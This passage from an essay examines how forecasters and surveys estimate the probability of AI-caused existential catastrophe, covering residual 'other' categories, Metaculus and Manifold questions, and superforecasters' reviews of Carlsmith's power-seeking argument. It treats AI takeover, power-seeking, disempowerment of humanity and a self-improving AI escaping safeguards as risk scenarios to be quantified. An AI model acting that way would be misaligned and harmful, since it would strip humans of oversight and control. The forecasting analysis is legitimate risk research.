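Ord's reason for choosing 1 in 30 is harder to find. In a 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris), he observed that people had discovered many of the known risks only in the past hundred years, and he saw no particular sign that such discoveries were running out. This supports a substantial residual, but not a specific number. He was discussing natural risks, for which he has a much better argument. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries.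 If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the risk must be far lower. This argument also covers undiscovered natural hazards, provided they haven't become more dangerous over time. There is no similar record for human-made risks, which make up nearly all of Ord's residual.

### Where unlisted AI routes are

All of these leftovers concern threats to humanity in general, so a forecaster would be wrong to add one to a model of AI risk. FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction by any route, so a superforecaster who worried about an AI disaster that nobody has described should have included it in that answer. The 0.38% therefore includes the unlisted AI routes, and the 0.53 points are for causes other than AI. To find a residual for AI, FRI would also have had to ask about particular AI routes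 and subtract their probabilities from the 0.38%.

People do confuse the two totals. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger at one point recalled the AI extinction figures as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which are the figures for extinction from all causes. Someone who took 1% as the total for AI and subtracted 0.38% as a listed part would get a residual of 0.62 percentage points that has nothing to do with AI.

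The older estimates are less clear because their AI categories are narrower. Sandberg and Bostrom's category covers people killed by superintelligent AI, so a disaster involving weaker systems could be in the residual. Ord's category is "unaligned" AI, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether this includes deliberate misuse or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, both of which Ord discusses in the book. If it doesn't, those routes may be in one of his other categories or missing from the table. Either way, readers can't tell how much of his 1 in 30 concerns AI.

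The estimates also cover different outcomes. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control to machines. FRI asked about deaths, as did Sandberg and Bostrom, so their estimates exclude that future.

### When the part is larger than the whole

In its 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked two questions whose answers should give a residual for AI. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so subtracting the second answer from the first should give the probability that it happens some other way, such as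 through deliberate misuse.

The median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, so the leftover is minus 5 points.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one wording or the other, so no individual gave contradictory answers. AI Impacts suggested that the result might come from chance differences between the groups, or from people's tendency to judge a specific story more probable than a general statement. Tversky and Koehler's support theory fits the second explanation, because respondents who read "inability to control" are given a mechanism, while those who read "future AI advances" have to think of one.

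The 2023 survey produced the same two medians with 2,778 respondents instead of 738, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. A third wording, which asked about AI advances causing the outcome within the next hundred years, also had a median of 5%.

The 5-point gap probably exaggerates the disagreement, though. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The 51% must come from the loss-of-control wording, since its median was 10%. If slightly fewer people had answered 10% or more, that median would probably have been 5% as well, and the leftover would have been zero, which would still be useless as an estimate of the risk from misuse and everything else.

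### Conditions for a usable subtraction

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The same people should answer every question, and the questions should all use the same outcome and deadline. They should also estimate any overlap between the listed routes, or work from definitions that rule it out. The analyst then subtracts each person's total for the listed routes from their overall estimate and summarizes the differences.

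Some of the differences will be negative, and discarding them as mistakes would bias the result. Suppose that nobody believes in any unlisted route, but careless answers scatter the differences around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of all the differences is zero, but the average of the positive ones is 1.6 points. An analyst who kept only those would report a residual about as large as Carlsmith's addition, even though all of it was noise. The negative differences show how large the noise is. If as many people are 2 points below zero as are 2 points above it, a typical difference of 2 points is not evidence that people believe in an unlisted route.

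The researcher can also show each respondent the discrepancy and ask what explains it. Someone whose listed risks add up to 9% and whose total is 12% might name a route for the missing 3 points, say that they represent doubts about the list, or admit that the total was a guess and lower it. Asking partly gives up the method's main advantage, that respondents never have to think about an empty category. It is still worth doing after they have recorded their first answers, because the researcher can't tell from those answers alone whether the discrepancy reflects a belief about unlisted routes or an arithmetic slip.

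## "Other" on forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms rarely meet the main condition for a usable subtraction, because their users choose which questions to answer. On Metaculus, one of the largest, a user called Tamay started the Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global catastrophes, in October 2018. The series later gained an "other risks" question, so the residual that forecasters stated can be compared with the one inferred from their other answers.

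Multiplying the answers to three questions in the series gives the probability of near-extinction from a particular cause. In the first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asks about a fall of that size within any five-year period. The second, posed for each cause, is how likely that cause is to be responsible if such a catastrophe happens. The third is whether a catastrophe from that cause would go on to reduce the population by at least 95% within 25 years of its start.

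The original causes were AI, biotechnology, nuclear war, climate change (including geoengineering) and nanotechnology. Natural pandemics were added in November 2021. Tamay (2021) added "other risks" to *Ragnarök Question Series* a month later, so for the first three years forecasters had nowhere to record the risk from unlisted causes.

In June 2026, the chained probabilities for AI in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* and its companion pages were 35%, 25% and 30%, which multiply to 2.6%. The table shows the same calculation for every cause, though some of the figures for other causes are up to a year and a half older.

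| Cause | Forecasters on the cause | Share of catastrophes | Chance of catastrophe | Chance it leads to a 95% decline | Chance of a 95% decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 468 | 25% | 8.8% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 220 | 23% | 8.1% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Nuclear war | 272 | 22% | 7.7% | 5% | 0.39% |
| Other risks | 33 | 20.6% | 7.2% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Climate change | 283 | 10% | 3.5% | 1% | 0.04% |
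| Natural pandemics | 77 | 9% | 3.2% | not asked | |
| Nanotechnology | 182 | 2% | 0.7% | 49% | 0.34% |
| Total | | 111.6% | 39.1% | | 5.7% |

"Other risks" ranks second to AI as a cause of near-extinction and makes up 30% of the total. These figures come from 33 people. Like the residual estimates from the superforecasters' tournament, the 1.7% for "other risks" doesn't belong in a model of AI risk.

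These numbers aren't stable either. Around October 2024, Tamay's question about an AI catastrophe causing a 95% decline stood at 68%, and the AI chain came to 30% × 37% × 68%, or 7.5%. That product has since fallen by almost two-thirds, while "Other risks" has barely moved. It was at 20.6% with 30 forecasters in December 2024, and at 20.6% again after three more had joined. If AI's share of catastrophes fell from 37% to 25%, other causes together had to gain 12 points, and some of that gain might well have gone to unlisted causes. "Other risks" probably barely moved because hardly any forecasters went back to the question.

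Until November 2024, Metaculus calculated a separate forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. In September 2023 that forecast was 0.13% for near-extinction from other risks and 3.4% for near-extinction from AI, a ratio of 1 to 26. In the table the ratio is about 2 to 3. The dates differ, so weighting may not explain all of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on the 1.7%.

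### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The shares in the table total 111.6%. In another set of readings, AI was at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, "other risks" at 21%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate change at 6% and nanotechnology at 3%. Those six total 105%, and adding biotechnology's 27% makes 132%.

Even when Metaculus collects related yes/no questions on one page, it treats them as independent, lets users skip any of them, and doesn't make the medians add up to 100%. Someone who visits only the AI question can answer 60% without having to lower the probability of anything else.

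Part of the excess over 100% may be legitimate. The questions seem to concern any catastrophe before 2100, not only the first, so a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both count. If the seven causes are independent and together give a 35% chance of at least one catastrophe, their shares should total about 119%. A total of 111.6% is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but 132% is too high even under these assumptions.

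When asked directly, people put the share for everything else at about 21% in both sets of readings, but subtracting the named causes from 100% leaves less. The six named causes in the table total 91%, which leaves 9%. In the other set, the named causes total 111%, which leaves minus 11%.

If the catastrophes are treated as independent and able to overlap, the leftovers become about 20% and 4%. The 20% almost exactly matches the stated share, but this isn't reassuring because the same method gives 4% from the other readings. The leftover depends on small movements in six other medians, most of which come from people who never looked at the "other risks" question.

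### What multiple-choice questions fix

Metaculus now has multiple-choice questions for topics where exactly one option can come true. Each forecaster's probabilities must total 100%, which rules out the arithmetic problem, provided the question's rules cover how to handle a catastrophe with two causes.

Making the answers add up to 100% doesn't make the share for "other" accurate. A forecaster whose answers fall short can press an "Auto-sum" button, which distributes the missing points in proportion to the answers already given. Suppose she enters 45% for AI takeover, 30% for misuse and 5% for "other", and stops because she can't think of anything else. The button changes these to 56%, 38% and 6%. If the missing 20 points expressed her doubt that the list was complete, they all belonged under "other", which should have been 25%. People made the same mistake when the battery was missing from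 the car diagram and they moved its share to the remaining branches.

Metaculus also scores multiple-choice questions differently from separate yes/no questions. Each yes/no question gets its own score, but a multiple-choice question is scored only on the probability the forecaster gave to the option that came true. Putting probability on "other" therefore lowers the score whenever a named option comes true. Over many questions, honest forecasters still score best because "other" occasionally comes true and makes up for those losses, but nobody will forecast many existential catastrophes and see the results.

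### Adding an option later

When someone discovers a new route to catastrophe, its probability should move out of "other". In a series of yes/no questions, this doesn't happen automatically. The Ragnarök series added natural pandemics just before "other risks". If the order had been reversed, early forecasters might have included pandemics in their answer for "other", and the probability of a pandemic catastrophe would now be counted twice unless they had updated that answer.

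Metaculus's FAQ gives no rule for adding an option to an open multiple-choice question. Under its general policy, administrators may clarify a question, preferably soon after it opens, but should avoid substantial changes in meaning that would be unfair to people who have already answered. In bad cases Metaculus annuls the question and scores nobody. Splitting "other" to add an option changes its meaning for anyone who has put probability there.

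A forecaster answering a question on how an AI catastrophe came about might put 50% on takeover, 30% on misuse and 20% on "other". If 15 of those 20 points were for gradual loss of human influence, and an administrator later adds that route as an option, she should give it 15% and leave 5% on "other". If she doesn't return to update her answer and the platform keeps the old one, she will appear to put 20% on routes nobody has named. If the platform discards her answer, it loses her views on takeover and misuse too. The question's author can avoid much of this by announcing in advance how additions will work.

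Manifold, a prediction market where people bet a play currency called mana, has a rule for adjusting bets on "Other" when someone adds a new answer. Traders buy YES or NO shares in an answer, and each share pays one mana if the trader is right, so the price of a YES share works as a probability. In the 2024 version of Manifold's source code (*create-answer-cpmm.ts*), the rule applied to markets whose probabilities must total 100%. Every holder of YES shares in "Other" kept them and received the same number of YES shares in the new answer. Holders of NO shares in "Other" instead received YES shares in each previously named answer.

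Suppose the AI question above is a Manifold market, where Mara holds 100 YES shares in "Other" and Jon holds 100 NO shares. After gradual loss of influence is added as an answer, Mara has 100 YES shares in it and 100 in the narrower "Other". Jon has 100 YES shares in takeover and 100 in misuse.

| What happens | Mara, before and after | Jon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0 | 100 |
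| Misuse | 0 | 100 |
| Gradual loss of influence | 100 | 0 |
| Something else | 100 | 0 |

Neither of them gains or loses, whatever happens. But adding an answer lowers the price of every existing answer, not just "Other". Manifold sells shares from a pool for each answer, and the code gives the new answer a small pool funded partly by a fee from the person who adds it. The prices then total more than 100%, so the code bets against all the answers equally until they total 100% again. If the original answers each have a pool of about 200 mana and the fee is 25, takeover falls from 50% to about 47%, misuse from 30% to 28%, and "Other" only from 20% to 19%. The new answer gets 6%.

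The old "Other" was at 20%, but its two successors together are at 25%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Most of the new answer's probability has come from takeover and misuse, which should not have changed. Alert traders can profit by correcting this, but in a market with few traders the distorted prices may last, and readers who see them will think that the unlisted routes have become more likely. The code also cancels standing offers to trade "Other" at a set price, so some of the people who cared most about that price have to place their offers again.

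### Markets on why AI goes well or badly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, created one of the best-known AI markets on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on what the reason for that outcome would be. The listed reasons include a worldwide halt to AI development and alignment turning out to be easier than Yudkowsky expects. To count as okay, the outcome must achieve at least 20% of the best attainable value and spare existing people from death or other awful fates.

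One option in the market covers wonderful outcomes that the other options don't describe well, with a warning that its meaning may change if more are added. It stood at 8% when the market had 559 traders, and a later copy of the Manifold page shows it at 16% with 593 traders. Other prices in the market are just as easy to move. One trader reported buying an option up from 1% to 8% on the theory that a broad class of superintelligent systems might come to value happiness. Its price later fell to 1.3%.

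This residual belongs to a list of ways to survive, like the list by Cappelen and colleagues, so it lowers the risk instead of raising it. If the listed routes give a 50% chance of survival, and 16% of the total chance of survival comes from unlisted routes, the total is 50% ÷ 0.84, or about 60%, and the risk drops from 50% to about 40%. But Yudkowsky's definition of "okay" is far more demanding than survival, so his market's 16% is a poor estimate of the share that comes from unlisted routes.

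Yudkowsky warns that his long list may inflate the probability people give to good outcomes, much as splitting a branch did on the car diagrams. He says his ability to invent fifteen stories is no evidence that things will turn out well. The market only compares reasons for a good outcome, so it doesn't measure how likely a good outcome is.

When users can write the options, they add jokes and advertisements as well as overlooked routes, and a bet on an advertisement takes probability from "other" just as a bet on a serious scenario would. In the user-submitted version of Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, the leading entries were the creation of a "truth economy", at 15%, and Yudkowsky finally listening to a user called Krantz, at 14%. The "truth economy" entry links to another of Krantz's markets.

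Duplicate options can also make the ranking of "other" misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a market on why OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Users added options that differed only slightly, such as dishonesty and manipulation, and most of the leading answers ended up giving the same explanation. If the probability of one explanation is split across four or five options, an "other" option at 15% could rank highest even though that explanation is much more likely.

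Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, which asks for the main cause, is closer to the question AI modellers need answered. Only 12 people had traded on it, and the leading answers were misaligned goals at 21%, bad actors at 18% and loss of control at 14%. "Other" had 7%, slightly below the 8.3% it would get from an even split among the twelve options.

The options overlap so much that the 7% would mean little even with a thousand traders. A misaligned AI system that improves itself, gets past weak safeguards and escapes human control fits at least four of them. The market also counts job losses and environmental damage as possible disasters, so it isn't limited to existential catastrophe. It pays out according to a consensus of authoritative sources and cancels all bets if there is none. Someone once resolved it by mistake, and a moderator reopened it because there was no evidence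 that a disaster had occurred.

### Questions that may never pay out

Forecasting platforms get much of their credibility from feedback, because people can see how predictions turn out and learn whom to trust. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), the questions on causes close in 2100. If there is no catastrophe by then (a 65% chance by the series' own estimate), there will be no cause to score. The question on whether an "other" catastrophe leads to a 95% decline has only a 7% chance of becoming relevant, and it is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2124.

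A selfish forecaster could do better by lying. Suppose he thinks an AI catastrophe has a 30% chance of killing at least 95% of people, and expects a 5% chance of surviving if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Only scores he lives to see matter to him, so he should weight each outcome by his chance of surviving it:

best report = (30% × 5%) ÷ (30% × 5% + 70% × 90%) = 2.3%

To maximize their score on a question about complete extinction, forecasters should report the lowest probability allowed, which is 0.1% on Metaculus. Metaculus users have joked about this strategy, but it seems unlikely that many follow it. One person in a discussion of the problem multiplied rough probabilities that the platform will exist in 2100, that a present-day user will be alive, and that the user will still care, and got about 1 in 10,000. At those odds, forecasters get almost no reward for either lying or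 thinking carefully, so they need their own reasons to get the answer right.

Betting adds a cost because it ties up traders' money. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone from Manifold acknowledged that long-range markets can be inaccurate because locking up money for ten years isn't worthwhile, and mentioned loans as a possible solution. A share certain to pay 100 mana in 2100 is worth about 3 mana today to a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Yudkowsky's market is set to close in 2200, though it could pay out much sooner. One of its traders proposed to Krantz that they both close their positions and put the money into something that would resolve earlier. Krantz declined, saying he bets mainly to inform people who influence research.

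Another trader in that market remarked that "you can't collect if you're dead". This problem is limited in that market because an okay outcome normally requires existing people to survive. The exception is the option in which civilization collapses before powerful AI arrives and a wiser civilization replaces it. Yudkowsky counts this as okay even if many people die, so traders have a reason to underprice it.

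Traders can't spend their winnings if a disaster kills them, which can badly distort prices in a market on disasters. A trader in Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* suspected that nuclear war and AI were priced too low for this reason. The table returns to the AI market from the worked example, before the new answer was added. It assumes that traders value mana only if they live to spend it, and gives them different chances of surviving each route.

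| Route | Believed probability | Chance of surviving it | Probability × survival | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 50% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Misuse | 30% | 50% | 15% | 42% |
| Other | 20% | 80% | 16% | 44% |

"Other" trades at 44%, more than twice the 20% probability everyone assigns to it, because the traders expect to survive the unlisted routes. If they assigned the same 20% but thought those routes were as deadly as a takeover, it would trade at 9%. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which assumption about survival the traders made.

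Paying forecasters before the outcome is known would avoid the problem that a catastrophe could kill the winners before they collect. The superforecasters' tournament did this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers. But that method suits named causes better than "other". A forecaster who has thought of a dangerous route nobody else has noticed should raise her own estimate for unlisted routes. If she can't persuade the others, though, she has a better chance of winning the prize by reporting their lower estimate.

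## Checking a model's result against a direct estimate

A forecaster can look for errors in her estimate without waiting until 2100 by estimating the same outcome in two ways, directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. She should write down the direct estimate first, because the product is hard to ignore once she has seen it. If the two disagree, she decides which to change.

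Reconciling the two estimates is the hard part. Suppose a forecaster's six steps multiply to 4% and her direct estimate is 10%. To raise the product to 10%, she would have to increase it by a factor of 2.5, which spread evenly over six steps means turning each 60% into about 70%. Few people could say which of those they really believe, so even a large gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and she has to look for its cause. She may find that she rated a step without assuming the earlier ones had happened, in which case the product should go up. She may notice that her direct estimate came from a vivid story and that she never counted how many things had to go wrong in it, in which case the direct estimate should come down. Or she may realize that her 10% includes a catastrophe that skips one of the steps. Then both estimates can be right, because they cover different outcomes, and the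 gap includes a residual, the probability of catastrophe by routes the model leaves out.

### What superforecasters made of Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, collected the figures for such a check on Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy gave the company a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report and answer the report's questions and some others about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, worked individually in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other as a team, and more superforecasters joined. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

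| | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the six figures | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
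| Overall figure given | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters' medians from the two rounds give conflicting evidence on whether multiplying many steps produces an answer that is too low. In the earlier round, in September, the medians for the individual steps multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median for the overall risk. In May 2023 they multiplied to about 0.2%, but the overall median was 1%, five times as high. Between the two rounds, the product fell by about three-quarters while the overall median more than tripled.

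The product of several medians is not generally the median of the product, as the first section explained, and the people who joined after September may have held different views. Rounding may also matter, since every median from May 2023 is a whole number, whereas most of the overall figures in September were below 1%. If the later forecasts had to be whole percentages, someone whose estimate was 0.3% had to enter either 0% or 1%.

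The superforecasters' doubts about the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, can't by themselves explain the May gap. Carlsmith considers that premise largely a matter of ethics. Even if everyone accepted it, the product would still fall short of 1%, because the first five medians multiply to a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity. To close the gap by itself, the median for the disempowerment premise would have to rise from 5% to 24%.

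### One forecaster at a time

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the gap. In the question, which appears in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's collection of responses to his report, Good Judgment first described the worry that an argument with many premises leads to numbers that are too low. It then asked whether the multiplied result would "differ significantly from the probability you would've given" by directly estimating the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true", and in which direction. The question was leading because it included reasons why a product might be too low but none why a direct estimate might be too high.

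The published spreadsheet has no column for the answers, but readers can use it to compare each person's prema probabilities with that person's overall figure. Eighteen of the 21 people gave a number for every premise. For 13 of those 18, the overall figure matches the product of their premise probabilities, allowing for rounding. The median of the 18 products is 0.2% and the median of the overall figures is 0.3%, so most of the September gap disappears when each person's probabilities are multiplied before the median is taken.

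Of the five whose figures don't match, one gave two sets of forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness. The spreadsheet shows only the averages of the two sets, and the averaged probabilities don't multiply to the averaged total. The other four mismatches are more informative.

| Superforecaster | Product of the six premises | Overall figure given |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
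| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of these four overall figures are above the product and one is below it. AI expert 4's overall figure is about 700 times the product. This expert gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, then put the overall risk at 5%. These numbers are so close together that they look like total probabilities for each event, not probabilities that assume the earlier steps had happened. If so, multiplying them counts the same doubts several times, and the 5% is a much better guide to the expert's beliefs than the product. This is a guess, because the expert chose not to publish a review. On average, the 18 overall figures exceed the products by about one percentage point, and four-fifths of that comes from AI expert 9.

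A further forecaster, who isn't among the 18, wrote "20% or around 0%" for the overall risk after giving premises that multiply to 0.0002%.

The 13 matches are weak evidence that multiplication works, because many of these people probably got their overall figure by multiplying, in which case it isn't an independent check on the product. Lifland did this when asked for his overall probability in the survey for the earlier reviewers. He wrote out the multiplication and gave its result, 30%, as he shows in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Lifland, 2022). The same doubt applies to the eight earlier reviewers whose overall figures match their products.

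Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher and one of the eight, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, and the summary of the reviews lists 0.4% as his overall figure. He later wrote, in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that the number had surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. That is about five times higher, a gap as large as the superforecasters' in May 2023, but the table shows no gap for him. Garfinkel thought the long chain of premises might have biased his answer downward, even if the argument really does need many things to be true.

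His direct estimate also had problems. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said he found it hard to put a probability on the report's central hypothesis because he couldn't picture what the world would be like, how the AI systems would exert their power, or how things would get to that point. For example, he wasn't sure whether a world run by emulated human minds would count as one in which humanity had lost power. Breaking the outcome into steps at least shows a forecaster which parts are unclear.

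### The 6% for 2200

The superforecasters gave a higher probability when asked whether, assuming that AGI exists by 2070, humanity would go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because of a loss of control of AGI. Their median in May 2023 was 6%. This question doesn't mention Carlsmith's premises, so the 5-point difference from the 1% for his version might seem to be a residual.

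However, the 6% applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and the superforecasters gave that a 40% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough probability of about 2.4% that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe occurs by 2200. That is only 1.4 points above the 1%, and the extra 130 years could account for the whole difference. The two questions also concern different systems. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, compared with 40% for AGI, so a takeover by an APS system that falls short of AGI would count towards the 1% but not the 6%.

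### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the kind of reasoning Good Judgment warned about in its question, in which someone divides an outcome into enough stages to make almost anything look improbable. Carlsmith's list of ways this can happen starts with the two biases from the first section: people fail to update on earlier premises and hesitate to give any premise a very high probability.

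Failing to update on earlier steps can cause a large error, because steps in an AI catastrophe often depend on the same thing. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will handle AI badly. If they do, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening, and if they handle it well, each has a 20% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those numbers gives 12.5%, but the correct probability of all three happening is 26%. Once one step has happened, governments are probably handling AI badly, so the next has a 68% chance and the one after that 76%. Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to Carlsmith's argument. He thinks much of the optimism about the different premises depends on warning shots, meaning smaller AI failures that alert people to the danger, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways.

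Forecasters who hesitate to give a step a high probability need a different remedy. A reader of the reviews pointed out that anyone with a little imagination can add dozens of conditions to a forecast, such as that no change in the laws of physics has destroyed the universe first. Giving ten such conditions only 99% each would lower the result by about a tenth. The reader advised being more wary of very low probabilities for a step than of very high ones, since giving a step 100% has the same effect as leaving it out.

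Carlsmith's remaining item is that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. This is the reason for adding a residual, and it applies even if every step is judged correctly. People who accuse a model of the multiple stage fallacy may therefore be asking for a bias correction, a residual or both.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reduced the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He thought this a bit too low for two separate reasons. He wrote that he had probably not corrected properly for the fallacy in such quick estimates, and that he also put some probability on catastrophes that don't quite fit all three premises. He didn't say how much either would add. Together they can add at most 23 percentage points, and probably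 add much less, because he expected most of the chance of survival to come from AI taking longer than he thought.

Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% is far above the 44% obtained by multiplying his probabilities for the six premises. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic for reasons to do with the multiple stage fallacy. If he kept his 77% for Possibility, the other five premises would have to average 97% instead of 89% to produce 65%. That would imply an 84% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible. He didn't revise the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he thinks he got wrong, or how much of the gap comes from his deference to pessimists. His overall figure may not be limited to the six premises, since its column in the table is described as the chance of doom by 2070, "not necessarily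 calculated from previous premises".

### Requirements that a direct estimate can hide

A direct estimate can err in the other direction. Suppose a builder needs deliveries from ten suppliers, each of whom independently has a 90% chance of being on time. He might well put the chance that everything arrives on time at 70%, because every supplier is reliable, but the right answer is about 35%. Carlsmith makes a similar point in reply to the charge of a multiple stage fallacy, arguing that squeezing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. He adds that a possible bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some outcomes do have many requirements.

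*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* continues the same dispute. It replies to a blogger who had estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, and it calls this the multiple stage fallacy. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them do is 59%, and at 80% each it is about one in three. The blogger had conceded that enough stages and some false modesty can make nearly anything sound improbable, but insisted that he had conditioned on the failure of the earlier stages, and that people also commonly forget to multiply when they should. His critics have to say which stage deserves a higher probability than he gave it, and why, rather than only name the fallacy.

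People can also check part of a chain, which makes it easier to locate a disagreement. Carlsmith's figures for Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking and Disempowerment multiply to just over 10%, his probability that APS systems will disempower nearly all of humanity if they are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. When someone raised that number in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that it didn't seem obviously overconfident to him, though he took some objections of this kind seriously. A reader who finds 10% absurdly low disagrees with him about those three premises. One who finds it reasonable but thinks his overall 5% is too low can look for the disagreement in the other three premises, or in routes outside them.

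### Rewording the argument

Carlsmith tried another check in an appendix, restating his argument in three other forms. One has three premises instead of six. The other two recast the three-premise and six-premise versions in terms of how humanity might avoid catastrophe.

| Version | Probabilities | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original six premises | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% |
| Three premises | 65%, 35%, 20% | 4.6% |
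| Three ways to avoid catastrophe | 35%, 65%, 80% | 4.6% |
| Six ways to avoid catastrophe | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds all four estimates to 5%, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure because he adjusted the numbers to be consistent. Each number in the versions about avoiding catastrophe is 100% minus its counterpart, so those versions had to give the same answer as their counterparts. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much to reduce bias, especially since he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

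The three-premise version is slightly inconsistent with the original. It drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe the original covers and some others. Its risk estimate should therefore be at least as high, but it is about half a percentage point lower. With the first two figures unchanged, the last would have to be at least 22.6% instead of 20%. The difference is too small to matter for his conclusion, but it shows that even a careful author can easily give a broader claim a lower probability.

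Giving each wording to different people would be a fairer test, since nobody could adjust one set of answers to fit another. Lifland suggested a wording that might well change the result, which asks how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy a dangerous system. He thinks the original leads readers to imagine one such system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. If 50 developers each independently have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 40%, but a reader who imagined only one of them would say 1%. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good outcome would bring in misuse, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe. Both wordings in such a test would have to cover the same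 catastrophes. Otherwise Carlsmith's objection would apply, and the difference between the answers would reflect the wider range of outcomes as well as the framing.

### Why these gaps don't measure unlisted routes

Good Judgment asked superforecasters for the probability that all six premises are true, which is also what the product of the conditional probabilities gives. A superforecaster's product and direct answer should therefore be equal, and any difference is an error in one or both. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a curious scientist would build a system that takes over, without any strong incentive to build it, would have to leave that 10% out of both numbers. Even a carefully measured gap between the two would therefore call only for a bias correction.

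To find a residual for power-seeking AI, a survey would also have to ask for the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, whether or not the six premises hold. The residual is this wider estimate minus the direct estimate for worlds where all six are true. Subtracting the product instead mixes the residual with any bias in the product. Lifland's figures have this problem because he compared his 30% product with 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, and he also believed that the decomposition made people's estimates too low. Part of his extra 5 to 10 points may therefore be a correction for that bias.

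A survey could avoid subtraction by asking about futures in which a premise fails. For Carlsmith's argument, it would need only three such questions, because power-seeking AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe if one of the later premises fails. The table uses Carlsmith's figures for the chance that each premise is the first to fail. The survey answers, which give the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe anyway, are invented.

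| Earliest premise to fail | Chance of this | Chance of catastrophe anyway | Added to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 35% | 1% | 0.35 points |
| Incentives | 13% | 2% | 0.26 points |
| Alignment Difficulty | 31% | 3% | 0.94 points |
| Total | 79% | | 1.55 points |

These answers happen to give a residual in the middle of Carlsmith's range of one to two points, but a critic can now see its components and dispute the 3%. The questions are also easier to think about than an empty "other" category, because each describes a particular kind of future. The designer could add an example to each, such as the curious scientist for Incentives. Examples would probably raise the answers, as the longer list of diagnoses did for the Stanford doctors, so only half of the respondents should see them.

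## Adjusting between inside and outside views

After finishing a model, with or without a residual, a forecaster still has to decide how far to trust the argument behind it. Most people adjust the model's number towards what they would have thought without the model, usually by feel, although there is a formula for this.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

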